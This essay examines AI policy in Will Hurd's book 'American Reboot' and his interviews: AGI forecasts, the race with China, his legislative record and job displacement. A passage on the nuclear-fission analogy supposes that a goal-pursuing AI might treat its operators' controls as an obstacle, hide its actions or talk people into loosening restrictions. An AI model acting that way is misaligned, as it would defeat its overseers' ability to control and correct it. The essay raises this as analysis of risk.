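# Artificial intelligence and technology in Will Hurd's "American Reboot"

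## The book and what Hurd meant by artificial intelligence

*American Reboot: An Idealist's Guide to Getting Big Things Done* is a political book by Will Hurd, a former CIA officer and Republican congressman from Texas. Simon & Schuster published it on 29 March 2022. Most of it concerns the Republican Party, leadership in Washington, domestic policy and foreign affairs. Its fifth and last theme is technology, including artificial intelligence (AI), meaning software that does tasks normally thought to need human intelligence. When the book came out, Hurd sat on the board of OpenAI, a San Francisco company that builds AI and released ChatGPT eight months later.

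Hurd earned a degree in computer science at Texas A&M University and joined the CIA in October 2000. He spent nearly a decade there recruiting spies, then helped build a cybersecurity company. He served three terms in the House of Representatives from January 2015 to January 2021, where he ran a subcommittee on information technology and coauthored a bipartisan bill on a national AI strategy. OpenAI (2021) announced on 3 May 2021 that it had appointed him to its board, citing his mix of technical and policy knowledge. By then he was also a managing director at the investment bank Allen & Company.

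### Where technology stands in the book

Hurd built the book around five national problems, which he set out in an August 2021 blog post, *So I'm Writing This Book…*. On his website's page for *American Reboot*, he lists five remedies in the same order.

| Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The Republican Party offers no vision for the future | Restore the party so that it catches up with a changing America |
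| Washington lacks honest leadership | Leaders who inspire and do not fearmonger |
| Income inequality threatens ordinary people's livelihoods | A domestic policy that empowers people, not the government |
| US economic and military dominance is no longer guaranteed | A foreign policy that makes enemies fear the country and friends love it |
| The next thirty years of technological change will make the last thirty look trivial | Take advantage of technology "before it takes advantage of us" |

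Hurd thinks the other four problems are failures or losses that have already begun, whereas the technology entry is a forecast, and nothing in it is bad in itself. The harm appears only in the remedy, where "before it takes advantage of us" could easily be read as a warning about machines. *Why is Tech Important?*, a January 2022 post written to introduce the book, instead describes the threat as a rival state with better tools taking advantage of Americans. Hurd said there that taking advantage of technology first would require government and business to understand "our main competitor", the Chinese Communist Party, and to work together as they had on the Manhattan Project.

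How much of the book deals with AI is unclear. The reviewer for Kirkus Reviews wrote that the topic "occupies a big chunk" of it, while Hurd said in the January 2022 post that he gave "a whole section" to AI, bioengineering, quantum computing, space and 5G mobile networks. Because AI shares that section with four other technologies, Kirkus's phrase may overstate how much of the book is about AI. The material seems to come late, since a reader's review on Goodreads quotes a line from page 210 of 288 about the New Cold War, Hurd's name for the contest with the Chinese government over advanced technology. In a blog post also titled *American Reboot* (2022), which he published two days before the book, Hurd said he did not want a policy book and hoped it would read more like a novel.

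Two excerpts from the book are free to read online. Simon & Schuster posts the first chapter, which is about winning votes in a largely Latino border district and mentions technology once, in a sentence on the New Cold War. Hurd's website has *Excerpt* (2022), a passage about his CIA years and the briefing in Kabul that pushed him towards Congress, where a visiting congressman asked him the difference between a Sunni and a Shia. Neither excerpt discusses AI. Without the printed book, readers can learn about the technology section mainly from Hurd's and the publisher's descriptions and the few phrases that reviewers quote. Hurd's interviews and blog posts from the same months give more detail about his ideas, but not necessarily about what he wrote in the book.

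### Dates

By Hurd's account, the book began in June 2019, when a talent agent drew some ideas out of him in a Washington hotel lobby. Eight months and sixty pages later, he met an editor at Simon & Schuster. He started writing in October 2020 and had a first draft by the first week of March 2021, a second by the first week of June and a third on 26 July. The last draft went to the printers in August 2021.

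Hurd completed the first draft before he joined OpenAI's board, which OpenAI announced before he finished the second, and he revised the manuscript twice afterwards. It is unclear from the dates whether he changed the pages on AI in those revisions. He finished the text fifteen months before ChatGPT appeared, so nothing in it can be a reaction to ChatGPT.

Hurd gave the fullest statement of his views from this period in an interview on Tech'ed Up, a podcast hosted by Niki Christoff. The transcript is undated, but the recording most likely dates from September 2021, just after the book went to the printers. Christoff said the book would come out in February 2022, a month earlier than it did. Hurd said that "a couple of weeks ago" the Chinese government had removed a well-known billionaire actress from the Chinese internet, which fits Zhao Wei, whose name and work disappeared from Chinese platforms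 in late August 2021. Hurd covered much of the same ground on a podcast from the chip maker Intel, in another undated interview he gave after leaving Congress.

### A tool with four components

Christoff began by asking what AI is. Hurd called it "a tool that reacts in human-like ways" and said he chose the word "tool" on purpose, "because humans still gotta be able to use it". He uses the same word in the book. Drew Holden's Washington Free Beacon review, *Hurd Mentality* (2022), quotes Hurd's wish for workers who can use AI "for the tool that it is".

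Hurd then said that most people name three components of artificial intelligence: data, algorithms and computing power. Machine learning combines them, and engineers use it to teach an algorithm from examples without writing out every rule. He gave the example of a driverless car, whose camera has to recognise a stop sign however the shade falls on it. Engineers therefore train the system on a million images of stop signs. The algorithm uses what it has learned to make decisions on the road, and fast computers, which need a good deal of energy, do the calculations.

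Hurd added a fourth component of his own, the policy on how people may use AI. Unlike the other three, it isn't needed for a system to run, but he seems to have included it so that nobody would treat the rules as an afterthought. The rules he proposed in 2021 were modest. He said algorithms should follow the law, starting with existing protections for civil rights and civil liberties, and developers could train them on how courts had applied the law in past cases so that they learned their "left and right bounds". This assumes that a system trained on the rules will follow them. Hurd did not ask whether it will, which is the central question in alignment, the work of making an AI system do what people intend.

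Hurd's written definition from January 2022 is narrower. It describes AI as software that reacts in human-like ways "in areas like visual perception, speech recognition and pattern recognition". He immediately followed it with a list of benefits, which were longer lives, safer nations and more efficient use of natural resources. Nearly all his examples from this period are of narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task or a limited set of tasks. They include mapping software, programs that detect signs of cancer in a patient's eye, music recommendations, and farming tools that raise yields with less water and land. "Tool" is a fair description of such systems, because a person picks the job, the software does it, and the person decides what to do with the result.

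### Artificial general intelligence in 2021

Hurd also told Christoff about "another thing called artificial general intelligence", or AGI, which he described as a state in which the algorithm is "smarter than most humans on most things". He added, "And we're going to get there", but gave no date or argument for the prediction. He did say it would take a great deal of computing power. On the Intel podcast he called AGI the "platinum standard" of the field and said it was "closer than most people expect".

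Hurd defined AGI differently in the two interviews. He told Intel it was an algorithm that can "truly operate like a human", and told Christoff it was one that outdoes most people. That difference matters less than the fact that both definitions cover only how capable the system is, and leave out whether it acts on its own initiative or waits for instructions. The word "tool" still fits a very capable system that only answers questions, but it fits badly when a system pursues a goal over weeks and chooses its own steps. Hurd included autonomy in a later post, *What Does AI Stand For?* (2023), which defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system" that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

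AGI appealed to Hurd in 2021 largely because of its economic promise. He cited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had written of a "Moore's Law for everything". Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. As Hurd described Altman's version, the price of everything people buy would halve every two years. Something that costs $100 today would then cost about $3 after a decade. "Why wouldn't we want to try to get there faster?" he asked. In the published transcript, neither he nor Christoff mentions that he sat on OpenAI's board, which might have affected how listeners judged his argument for speed.

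### The comparison with nuclear fission

In both interviews, Hurd compared AI to nuclear fission, which produces clean power when controlled but, when uncontrolled, produces weapons that, as he told Christoff, "could destroy the world".

When a nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. Physicists write *k* for the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. Reactors and bombs both use this chain reaction, but at different values of *k*. Reactor operators hold *k* at 1, partly with rods that absorb neutrons, so the reaction runs at a steady rate. In a bomb, *k* is well above 1, and the number of fissions grows as *k* to the power *n* after *n* generations. At *k* = 2, a single fission becomes about 10²⁴ after eighty generations, which takes roughly a millionth of a second.

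Hurd was less exact about what control means for AI. Christoff took him to be saying that a technology can serve good or evil, and Hurd did not dispute this. On the Intel podcast, he made the comparison while discussing the tension between using AI and protecting civil liberties, then discussed the Chinese government's treatment of the Uyghurs. On this reading, whether AI is controlled depends on whether the people using it are bound by law.

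Control means something slightly different in physics. The chain reaction in a bomb is uncontrolled, even though the bomb's owners decide when it happens. In a reactor accident, the operators lose control of the process and nobody wants the result. Hurd's comparison can cover both misuse and accidents, but almost all of his examples were of misuse.

The comparison fails once a system can act for itself. Uranium has no aims. Control rods change only how many neutrons it absorbs, and it cannot feign good behaviour during an inspection. Engineers can calculate *k* before they start a reactor and measure it while it runs. An AI system that pursues a goal may treat its operators' controls as an obstacle, and could in principle hide what it is doing or talk someone into loosening the restrictions. Engineers have no single measurement of how close such a system is to escaping control. Hurd did not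 address this objection, which has little force against a program that looks for tumours in scans but a good deal against the AGI he was predicting in the same conversation.

Hurd did not address licensing in either interview. Governments require companies to have a licence to run reactors, so licensing would have been an obvious next step if AI resembled fission. His 2021 remedy was instead to apply existing law and move faster.

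### What he feared and what he dismissed

The danger Hurd described most vividly was persuasion. He asked Christoff's listeners to imagine software that "knows absolutely everything about you and can talk to you", as good as the best marketer or influencer and tailored to one individual. For Intel, he described an algorithm that studies a single person and tries to influence what that person does, repeated for 2 billion people. He offered no experiment or measurement in support, but he had spent years persuading people to betray secrets, and he raised this specific worry about conversational AI before most of the public had used a chatbot.

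His other great fear was authoritarian government. He said that Chinese officials had used AI to search the internet for every mention of the vanished actress. He also pointed to Hong Kong and the Uyghurs, and recalled the death and destruction Mao Zedong caused without such technology. He worried about sabotage too, with attackers corrupting the data a system learns from. He credited Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* with predicting this, which is a loose reading, since the stories are about robots with built-in laws. In all these cases, a person or government intends harm and AI makes it easier.

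Hurd dismissed the idea that AI was itself the danger. "I'm not worried about artificial intelligence becoming the Terminator," he told Christoff, and he said that Skynet, the network that turns on humanity in those films, "certainly wouldn't happen until we actually achieve quantum supremacy". This is a weak reason. Quantum supremacy means that a quantum computer performs some calculation beyond the practical reach of ordinary machines. Google had announced such a result in October 2019, though IBM disputed it, and in any case a system doesn't need a quantum computer to escape its makers' control. On the Intel podcast, his reason was that nobody has indestructible materials. That rules out the film's robot but doesn't address what a program outside its makers' control might do through a network.

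But Hurd knew the serious version of the argument. He told Christoff that some people who develop AI think a race towards AGI is bad because "somebody is going to cut corners", which could create "that thing that gets out of control". It is unclear from the transcript how far he shared this worry or was only passing it on. He did not answer it, and went on to say that the Chinese government does not care about privacy or civil liberties before turning to 5G.

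## Competition with China and the government's role

Hurd wanted the United States to move fast on AI because he thought it was already in a race with China, which he called the New Cold War. Hurd (2021), in *The New Cold War with the Chinese Government*, called it a war because he believed the Chinese government's main foreign policy aim was to replace the United States as the sole superpower by 2049. He called it cold because the two sides were not yet shooting at each other, although he thought the Chinese Communist Party would use force if it had to. He called it new because he saw China as a "frenemy" and "a peer and potentially a superior".

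Hurd wrote that his quarrel was with the Chinese government, not with Chinese people or Chinese Americans. He thought the United States and China "can and should coexist" and keep trading profitably, and he did not call for the Chinese government to fall. Winning therefore meant inventing faster than China and building alliances strong enough to punish rule-breaking.

### The argument in four steps

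1. The country that leads in advanced technology will lead the rest of the century.
2. The Chinese government has said that it wants that lead.
3. The winner's tools become the world's standard and carry the winner's values.
4. American government and business must therefore work together, as they did on the Manhattan Project.

Hurd argues in the book that the government and private companies should work together to win the New Cold War, according to the Publishers Weekly review. The rest of the argument comes from his blog posts and interviews, and he may have put it differently in the book.

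In his January 2022 post, Hurd compared AI, bioengineering and quantum computing to the steam engine, the assembly line and the internet, which he said had changed who led the world. He told Tech'ed Up that the only thing he agreed with Vladimir Putin on was that whoever masters AI will master the world.

Not all of Hurd's historical examples support his argument. In *It's Time for An American Reboot*, Hurd (2022) began with the fall of Rome to the Goths, which is a story about complacency, since the Goths did not have better technology than the Romans. The Soviet space programme is a harder case for him, because the Soviet Union put the first satellite and the first person into orbit and still lost the Cold War. Hurd's explanation was that an authoritarian government can get somewhere first by putting all its resources into one goal, but then cannot adapt. If he is right, arriving first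 matters less than what a country does with the technology afterwards, which seems at odds with his urging everyone to hurry.

Hurd insisted that China's aim to become the only superpower was "not my opinion", since Chinese leaders had stated it themselves, in English, since at least May 2015. He did not name a document, but that month the Chinese government published Made in China 2025, an industrial plan. Its goal for 2049 is leadership in manufacturing, so the larger claim about superpowers is Hurd's inference. There is better evidence that China aims to lead in AI. In 2017 it adopted a strategy to become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, and the House of Representatives cited that strategy in a 2020 resolution that Hurd coauthored.

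Hurd feared that if adversaries' tools became the global standard, their governments could further restrict their own citizens' speech and civil liberties, and could gain access to Americans' medical and bank records, company research and even classified intelligence. His main example was Huawei, the Chinese maker of 5G network equipment. He asked listeners to imagine driving on a highway that somebody else owns. The owner can't get into the car, but can put up a stoplight or build a trap door under the car.

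That is a fair description of network equipment, whose maker might be able to interrupt traffic or spy on it. But Hurd overstated the importance of 5G itself. He said it would cut the trip from a phone to the cloud and back to "like a nanosecond". Light travels only about 30 centimetres in that time, and engineers designed 5G for delays of around a millisecond, a million times longer. He also called 5G part of the infrastructure needed "to truly have artificial intelligence", yet the chatbots that soon followed run in data centres and work over ordinary broadband.

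The highway comparison also fits AI models less well. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, so the developer cannot stop people from using them. But a model trained to avoid subjects censored by Beijing may still avoid them wherever it runs, so Hurd's point about values applies better than his point about control.

The Manhattan Project was the US Army's secret programme to build the first atomic bombs, and companies such as DuPont built and operated its plants. The government paid for the work and owned the result. AI companies mostly raise their own money, own their models and compete for customers. The comparison also fits poorly with what Hurd said about the Soviet Union, because he thought authoritarian governments were good at pushing a country's resources in one direction. He put his own faith in "American creativity"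 and "entrepreneurship". He seems to have wanted the government and companies to cooperate as they did in the 1940s, but without the government being in command. He did not explain how much direction it should give.

### What Hurd wanted the government to do

Most of the detail here comes from outside the book. In 2020, while still in Congress, Hurd wrote a foreword to *#Tech2021* for the German Marshall Fund, a think tank on transatlantic relations whose board he sat on. He advised the next administration to start with data and computing power, which he called the "chokepoints" of AI. He argued that if the government published more high-quality data, small companies and researchers could compete on their ideas rather than on who owned the best private data set. He also wanted academics to have more access to supercomputers.

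Hurd also wanted the government to use AI. *Chairman Will Hurd Opening Statement* (Hurd, 2018), delivered at a hearing in March 2018, set the goal that every dealing with the federal government should take less time, cost less and be more secure. He later asked Tech'ed Up's listeners why a passport renewal took six weeks, and said AI could cut a six-month background check to six days. Federal policy has since moved in the direction he wanted, at least in defence and intelligence. In a June 2026 memorandum, President Trump told national security agencies to adopt AI faster while keeping their systems "robust, steerable, controllable", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

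Agencies would need technical staff to do any of this. Hurd had tried and failed in Congress to create what he called a cyber national guard. A student who took a three-year scholarship in cybersecurity would owe the government six years of work, perhaps at the Census Bureau or the Department of Commerce. After that, a private employer would lend the person back for 45 days a year. He also wanted to let short-term officials keep their shares in technology companies, so that a successful founder might serve for a year without pay. This could attract good people, but some of them would advise on rules or contracts that affect their own wealth, and Hurd offered no safeguard against that in the interview.

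Immigration was another source of talent, and the book itself covers it more fully. *A New American Operating System* (2022), a Purple Principle podcast episode about the book, describes "brain gain" as one of the book's immigration proposals. Hurd said there that a Chinese student who earns a doctorate in AI at an American university should be able to stay. "If the Chinese are gonna steal our technology, let's steal their engineers," he said.

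Hurd wanted the United States to work through alliances, as it had with the Marshall Plan and NATO, and that meant settling its dispute with Europe over privacy. He thought some early European rules were attempts to hold back American companies, but he also thought Europe was about 18 months ahead in setting policy. He said "we need a privacy standard" but didn't say what it should include.

His rule for the algorithms was "follow the law". Christoff gave the example of mortgages. A lender may not discriminate, whether a clerk or a program makes the decision. Hurd (2024), in *I Was on the Board of OpenAI*, later made this more specific, demanding that no industry get an exemption because AI is new. Under his version, those who build a banking tool and those who deploy it would both be subject to banking law.

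Regulators can apply this principle without waiting for Congress to agree on a definition of AI, but it covers only what the law already forbids. Hurd's most vivid warning in 2021 was about software that studies a person and talks them into things, and much of what such software does would be legal. Courts also tend to act after the harm has occurred. This is tolerable when a bank wrongly refuses a mortgage, but much less so for an accident on the scale that his comparison with nuclear fission implies.

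### His record in Congress

Hurd has overstated his record on AI in Congress. In January 2023 he wrote that he had hosted "the first hearings in the history of Congress" on the subject, and he repeated the claim in *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence*, a page from his 2023 presidential campaign. Robin Kelly, his Democratic partner on the subcommittee, had made the same claim in a 2020 speech in the Congressional Record. At the hearing on 14 February 2018, however, Hurd had called it only the first "in a series".

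Hurd and Kelly both described Hurd's hearings on AI as the first in Congress. They may have been the first in the House, but Senator Ted Cruz had held one in the Senate more than fourteen months earlier, on 30 November 2016, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016). The witnesses included Greg Brockman, a cofounder of OpenAI, and Cruz warned about ceding leadership in AI to China, according to his office's *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*.

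In *Reforming American Democracy* (2022), an episode of the podcast This is Democracy released the day before the book, Hurd also said he had got his last piece of legislation, a national strategy on AI, "signed in the law". Donald Trump, who was president at the time of that legislation, signed no such bill.

On 8 December 2020 the House passed Resolution 1250, which Hurd and Kelly had prepared with the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank. According to the Congressional Record, Representative Paul Tonko asked for unanimous consent to take it up, nobody objected, and the House agreed to it without a recorded vote. A resolution of this kind expresses the opinion of one chamber and does not go to the Senate or the president.

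The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, a separate measure, did become law. It began as a House Science Committee bill, which the House included in its version of the annual defence bill. The Senate's version had no equivalent, but the Act remained in the bill after the two chambers negotiated, according to the Computing Research Association's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act Inches Closer to Passage* (2020). *Legislative Roundup*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the first votes on the defence bill. Trump vetoed the bill over other matters, including legal protections for social media companies, but Congress overrode him. Inside Global Tech's *Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act Signal the Importance of AI* (2021) records the override votes.

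| | House Resolution 1250 | National AI Initiative Act |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Hurd and Kelly | House Science Committee |
| Purpose | Principles for a national AI strategy | A federal AI initiative, with an office to coordinate it |
| House | Unanimous consent, 8 December 2020 | 335–78, 8 December 2020, in the defence bill |
| Senate | No role | 84–13, 11 December 2020 |
| President | No role | Vetoed the defence bill |
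| Override | None | House 322–87, 28 December 2020; Senate 81–13, 1 January 2021 |
| Legal force | None | Law |

Hurd may have conflated the two, since the House approved both on the same day. His campaign page also credits him with "the first National Strategy for AI", but the resolution's findings list earlier plans, including the Obama administration's 2016 research strategy and Trump's 2019 executive order on American leadership in AI. He and Kelly did produce a detailed text that nobody in a divided House objected to. It contains 78 recommended actions, according to MeriTalk's *National AI Strategy Bill Clears the House*. In September 2020 Hurd described it more modestly as a framework for the next couple of Congresses to debate, according to Rep. Robin Kelly's office's *National AI strategy resolution could pass during lame duck session* (2020).

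### If a race makes developers cut corners

Hurd brought up AI developers' fear that a race would lead somebody to cut corners. His closest answer was that the Chinese government does not care about privacy or civil liberties. That is a reason to want China to lose, but it answers the fear only if losing to China is more likely, or worse, than losing control of AI.

An invented example shows how much the case for speeding up depends on the numbers assumed. Suppose Americans value winning the race at 1, a Chinese win at 0.5, and a loss of control by anyone at 0. If both countries are careful, each has an even chance of winning and the risk of losing control is 1%, so the expected value is 0.99 × 0.75, or about 0.74. If only the United States speeds up, its chance of winning might rise to 70%, making the expected value 0.85 × (1 − *a*), where *a* is the new risk of losing control. Speeding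 up is worth it as long as *a* stays below about 13%. But China would probably speed up too. If the odds then return to even, the expected value is 0.75 × (1 − *a*), and the Americans have taken on more risk without improving their chance of winning.

Hurd gave no estimate of any of these quantities. He also treated the race as one between governments, even though companies in the same country can push each other to cut corners. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling advanced AI, wrote in May 2024 that safety there had "taken a backseat to shiny products", in a post that Fortune (2024) reproduced. Hurd had left OpenAI's board eleven months earlier, and he remembered that most of its conversations were about safety and alignment. Both accounts could be true, since a board can talk about safety while managers rush a product out. Beating China would not relieve the pressure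 to be first to market, which Hurd conceded in his 2024 essay might compromise responsible development.

Hurd had a better answer in his own resolution. It urged the government to talk to China and Russia about "shared concerns about artificial intelligence safety" and to set up crisis communications so that a malfunction would not escalate into a conflict. It also recommended that national security agencies limit AI to non-critical tasks until the systems were reliable enough for more. These measures address the accident that worried the developers, though they would not stop a race. Hurd mentioned neither recommendation when the subject came up in 2021.

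Politicians still argue about this, and not along party lines. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, wrote in *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation* (2026) that slowing down "will ensure that China writes the rules for the next century". Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked a panel of experts whether the race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to an article posted by Rep. Min's office.

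### Who pays

Holden asked in the Washington Free Beacon how the country could spend enough to leapfrog its rivals in technology without adding to a record national debt. He found Hurd "mostly silent" on this and similar questions. The 2020 resolution does not answer that question either. It called for significantly more federal research money, wider broadband and possible tax incentives without giving a total cost or a way to pay for them.

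Holden's objection is a good one, but it doesn't apply equally to everything Hurd wanted. Publishing government data, admitting more engineers and enforcing existing law are cheap. Private investors have paid for most of the AI boom, leaving the government to pay for basic research, public computing and schools. Even the Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, less than 1% of American spending on World War II. But Hurd wanted a permanent lead in five technologies, which is harder to afford than a single project with a clear end.

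### The gap in 2026

In 2021 Hurd said of the competition with China that "the best-case scenario is that we're tied right now". Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025 that the United States had a comfortable lead in AI in 2020 and that the gap had begun to close significantly by 2024. Kratsios has a political interest in this account, because he served in Trump's first administration and his dates place the decline under Joe Biden. But Hurd was probably too pessimistic about AI, regardless of who led in 5G. OpenAI, an American company with Hurd on its board, set off the chatbot boom a year later.

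American companies still have the strongest public models at the end of 2026, with the best Chinese ones some months behind. The gap may be smaller for particular skills. The Heritage Foundation's *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment* suggests that inexpensive Chinese open models "may nearly match" the hacking abilities of Fable, a leading model from the American company Anthropic. That claim is tentative, but even a rough match would mean that a lead in a dangerous skill can shrink within months.

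Chinese developers may have kept up partly through distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had done this with OpenAI's models. The technique is common, but OpenAI forbids customers from using it to build competing models. It is unclear how much of China's progress distillation explains.

If OpenAI was right about DeepSeek, Hurd's complaint that China takes American technology has some support, but his prediction that China would "always" have more data looks less useful, since one of its leading developers sought the output of American models. Distillation also weakens the case for speed, because each better American model gives rivals better output to train on. And a country that trails by a few months can still set the world's standard if its models are cheap and free to download. Hurd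 leaves out this possibility by assuming that everybody will use the leader's tools.

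## Jobs, skills and the workforce

Hurd wanted workers who could use AI as a tool, and he hoped to spare the average American needless "economic hardship and pain", according to passages from the book quoted in Drew Holden's Washington Free Beacon review. Holden says Hurd spent three paragraphs on schools, calling for less red tape, higher teacher pay, more power for schools and coding lessons, before turning to the shortage of computer engineers.

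This advice fits the book's wider outlook. Hurd titled its third part "Prosperity Should Be a Product of Empowering People Not the Government". In the first chapter, he described opportunity as letting everyone move up the economic ladder "through free and fair markets". A school that teaches a girl to code gives her a skill, and the market sets its value. This approach offers less to a fifty-year-old truck driver, who would need an income while retraining and then an employer willing to hire a beginner.

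Holden objected, asking what would happen to the truck drivers, receptionists, accountants and cashiers whose jobs AI would take. He wrote that Hurd's advice was to pull ourselves up by our bootstraps and learn to code so that the American economy "stays the most important economy in the world".

Holden may have joined two separate points. He supplied the phrase about bootstraps himself and took only the words about the economy from Hurd. In a 2022 interview with the Ripon Society, a Republican policy group, Hurd used almost the same words about the contest over 5G, AI and biotechnology, and did not mention displaced workers. Hurd also seems to have meant the coding lessons for children. But if he never intended to turn cashiers into programmers, Holden's complaint would be stronger, because the lines Holden quotes would then contain nothing to help cashiers.

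Hurd had already looked into the subject while preparing his 2020 resolution. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *An AI National Strategy for Congress* describes a year of work that gathered views from more than 80 organisations and individuals and led to four white papers, including one on the workforce.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Hurd tends not to distinguish between three claims: AI changes the tasks within jobs, AI removes some jobs, and training lets displaced workers move to new jobs. Any of these could be true while the others are false.

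The claim about tasks is the easiest to test because researchers can compare how much work people in the same job finish, and how well they do it, with and without the software.

Faster work eliminates jobs only if demand grows less than output per worker. If each worker's output rises by a fraction *g* and customers buy a fraction *q* more, employment is multiplied by (1 + *q*)/(1 + *g*). In a 2023 post, Hurd gave the example of the spinning jenny, a machine that did the work of eight spinners. Customers would have had to buy eight times as much thread to keep every spinner employed. In 1768 a group of spinners broke into the inventor's house and destroyed his machines.

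Researchers therefore need to compare headcounts in the occupations that AI affects most with those in similar occupations that it affects less. Otherwise they may blame AI for job losses caused by a recession or by work moving abroad. In November, CNN (2025) reported on a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner that would require large companies and government agencies to report AI-related hires, layoffs and displacement every three months. These reports would help, although they would rely on employers to judge why a job was lost.

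Training is the hardest to assess. Researchers have to follow displaced people for several years and compare the earnings of those who trained with those of similar people who did not. Counting vacancies isn't enough, because the jobs may be in another city or require years of experience. The way Washington funds training makes the earnings comparisons difficult. In Fox News' *Inside the 'good, bad and unthinkable' of artificial intelligence*, the head of the Bipartisan Policy Center complained that it scatters workforce money across dozens of programmes, "each measuring success differently".

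### Hurd's reply in 2023

Hurd gave his fullest account of AI and employment in *Will Robots Take My Job?* (2023), though he never answered Holden by name. He expected AI to automate some jobs completely and transform others, but thought the country could avoid significant unemployment if it acted at once.

Hurd based part of his case on a labour shortage. He wrote that the United States had roughly 10 million unfilled jobs in early 2023 but only about 6 million people available to fill them. He put 7 million of the jobs in warehouses, transport and retail, and said many warehouse suppliers expected to run out of people to hire by 2024. On these figures, machines could fill about 4 million jobs without putting anybody out of work.

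The total of 10 million is about right, but the 7 million is too high. In the government's monthly survey, retail, wholesale, transport, warehousing and utilities together had around 2 million openings at the time. The shortage had also ended by July 2025, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 7.2 million openings in the whole economy and about as many unemployed people.

Even a real shortage would have been a weak answer to Holden, because a displaced cashier might look for work in warehouses or delivery, where jobs need little training. If robots fill those vacancies, nobody loses a job immediately, but the cashier has fewer jobs to move into later.

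In the post, Hurd proposed broader remedies than those Holden found in the book. He wanted more money for vocational and technical training, more investment in science and mathematics education, and computer science as a standard subject from middle school (about age eleven). His advice also went beyond "learn to code", placing creativity, problem-solving and knowledge of a particular field alongside programming and statistics.

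Only the vocational training would reach most people already at work, and Hurd described it as preparation for careers "in AI and related fields". It is a somewhat better answer for Holden's receptionist than the book gave, but it is still thin. Hurd did not say how much the training would cost, how long a course would last or how people would support themselves while taking it.

Hurd was not always careful with numbers about jobs. In the post, he cited a May 2023 Morning Consult poll in which 65% of American adults were concerned that AI could lead to job losses. On his campaign page, he changed this to a much stronger claim, "65% of Americans think AI will take their job". He also put "AI threatens 85 million jobs worldwide" at the top of the page without naming a source. The number matches a 2020 World Economic Forum forecast that machines would displace 85 million jobs by 2025, but the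 forecast also included 97 million new jobs.

### The forecast gets sharper

In his primer *What Does AI Stand For?*, Hurd predicted that machines with AGI would "wipe out a significant number of jobs", "white collar, blue collar and no collar" alike, and that a few "AI tycoons" would end up with much of the wealth. He first posted the primer in January 2023 and revised it in January 2024, so it is unclear whether he wrote these lines before or after his presidential campaign.

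Hurd took a list of threatened occupations from *AI Superpowers*, a book by the investor Kai-Fu Lee. The list includes paralegals, stock analysts and radiologists, as well as accountants and truckers, two of the four groups Holden had accused him of forgetting. By this point Hurd had largely accepted Holden's premise about what AI would do.

The prediction about tycoons is a problem for the philosophy of *American Reboot*. In the book's first chapter, Hurd objected to "market manipulation by a handful of people", and in a 2022 WNYC interview, *Will Hurd's 'American Reboot'*, he called power concentrated in a few hands "ultimately a bad thing". But a company could earn most of the income from AGI without manipulation, by selling the best product in a free market. To spread that income, the government would probably have to tax it or take a share of it, and Hurd proposed neither in the primer.

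Hurd expected AGI to create new kinds of work and make life easier in the long run. His evidence was a 2017 estimate by the accounting firm PwC that AI could add up to $15.7 trillion to the world economy in 2030. That estimate was about AI in general, so it is weak support for a claim about AGI.

In August 2023, Hurd told Margaret Hoover in PBS's *Will Hurd* (2023) that technologies like AI would "upend every single industry" in "two or three years", not ten. He thought the result could be either a lot of unemployment or better-paid work. His main proposal for workers was an AI tutor for everybody, from a seventh grader learning algebra to "a grown man that's looking to change careers".

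This forecast is bolder than the one in the primer because it has a deadline and does not depend on AGI. The deadline passed in August 2026, and Hurd was probably too early about the economy as a whole. "Upend" is vague, but a tool can hardly upend an industry in which few companies use it. In the Census Bureau's regular survey, only about one in ten American companies was using AI to produce goods or services in the summer of 2025, two years after the interview. Unemployment had risen only from 3.8% in August 2023 to 4.3% in August 2025.

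Will Rinehart offered a likely reason in testimony to Congress's Joint Economic Committee. He argued that AI may transform tasks, jobs, firms and markets, but frictions and transition costs will slow its spread. A hospital or bank, for example, has to change its procedures and retrain its staff before it gets much from even a capable new tool.

### Should every child learn to code?

Software is the industry where Hurd's deadline looks best, which is awkward for his advice to teach coding.

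He had been giving that advice for years. In a 2016 article for the San Antonio Report, he wrote that Texas had an estimated 42,000 computing jobs to fill but had produced only 2,100 computer science graduates the year before. The comparison exaggerates the gap, since many people enter computing with other degrees or none. Hurd himself told Tech'ed Up that none of the great hackers he knew had gone to college for cybersecurity.

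The 2016 article also announced that a nonprofit called Bootstrap would train 40 middle school mathematics teachers from Hurd's district to teach programming in their existing classes. Intel, Dell, Facebook and Brocade would pay for it. Schools would not have to hire anyone, which was a sensible way around the shortage of computer science teachers he later described on the podcast. But 40 teachers is a very small start for a district almost as large as Georgia.

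Hurd usually compared coding and data analysis to typing. When he was young, he said, nobody could get a job without knowing how to type, and these skills would become just as basic. He may not have realised how apt the comparison is. Typing became a universal skill, but the occupation of typist nearly vanished because managers could write their own letters. If coding goes the same way, most people will use it to some extent, but few will earn a living from it alone.

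There are already signs of this. In *Coding costs nothing now. America is about to strike gold* (Washington Examiner, 2026), a volunteer at a Las Vegas programming contest wrote that such contests used to take a weekend and now take two hours. The winner built an augmented reality boxing game that would once have taken a few days.

A contest game does not have to be secure or keep working for years, though. Writing code is only part of making commercial software, and people still have to decide what to build and check that the result is good.

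Beginners seem to have suffered first. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in payroll records that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its late 2022 peak by July 2025. AI may not explain all of this, since technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and borrowing later became more expensive. The decline is still a problem for a policy that would send many more young people towards the same entry-level jobs.

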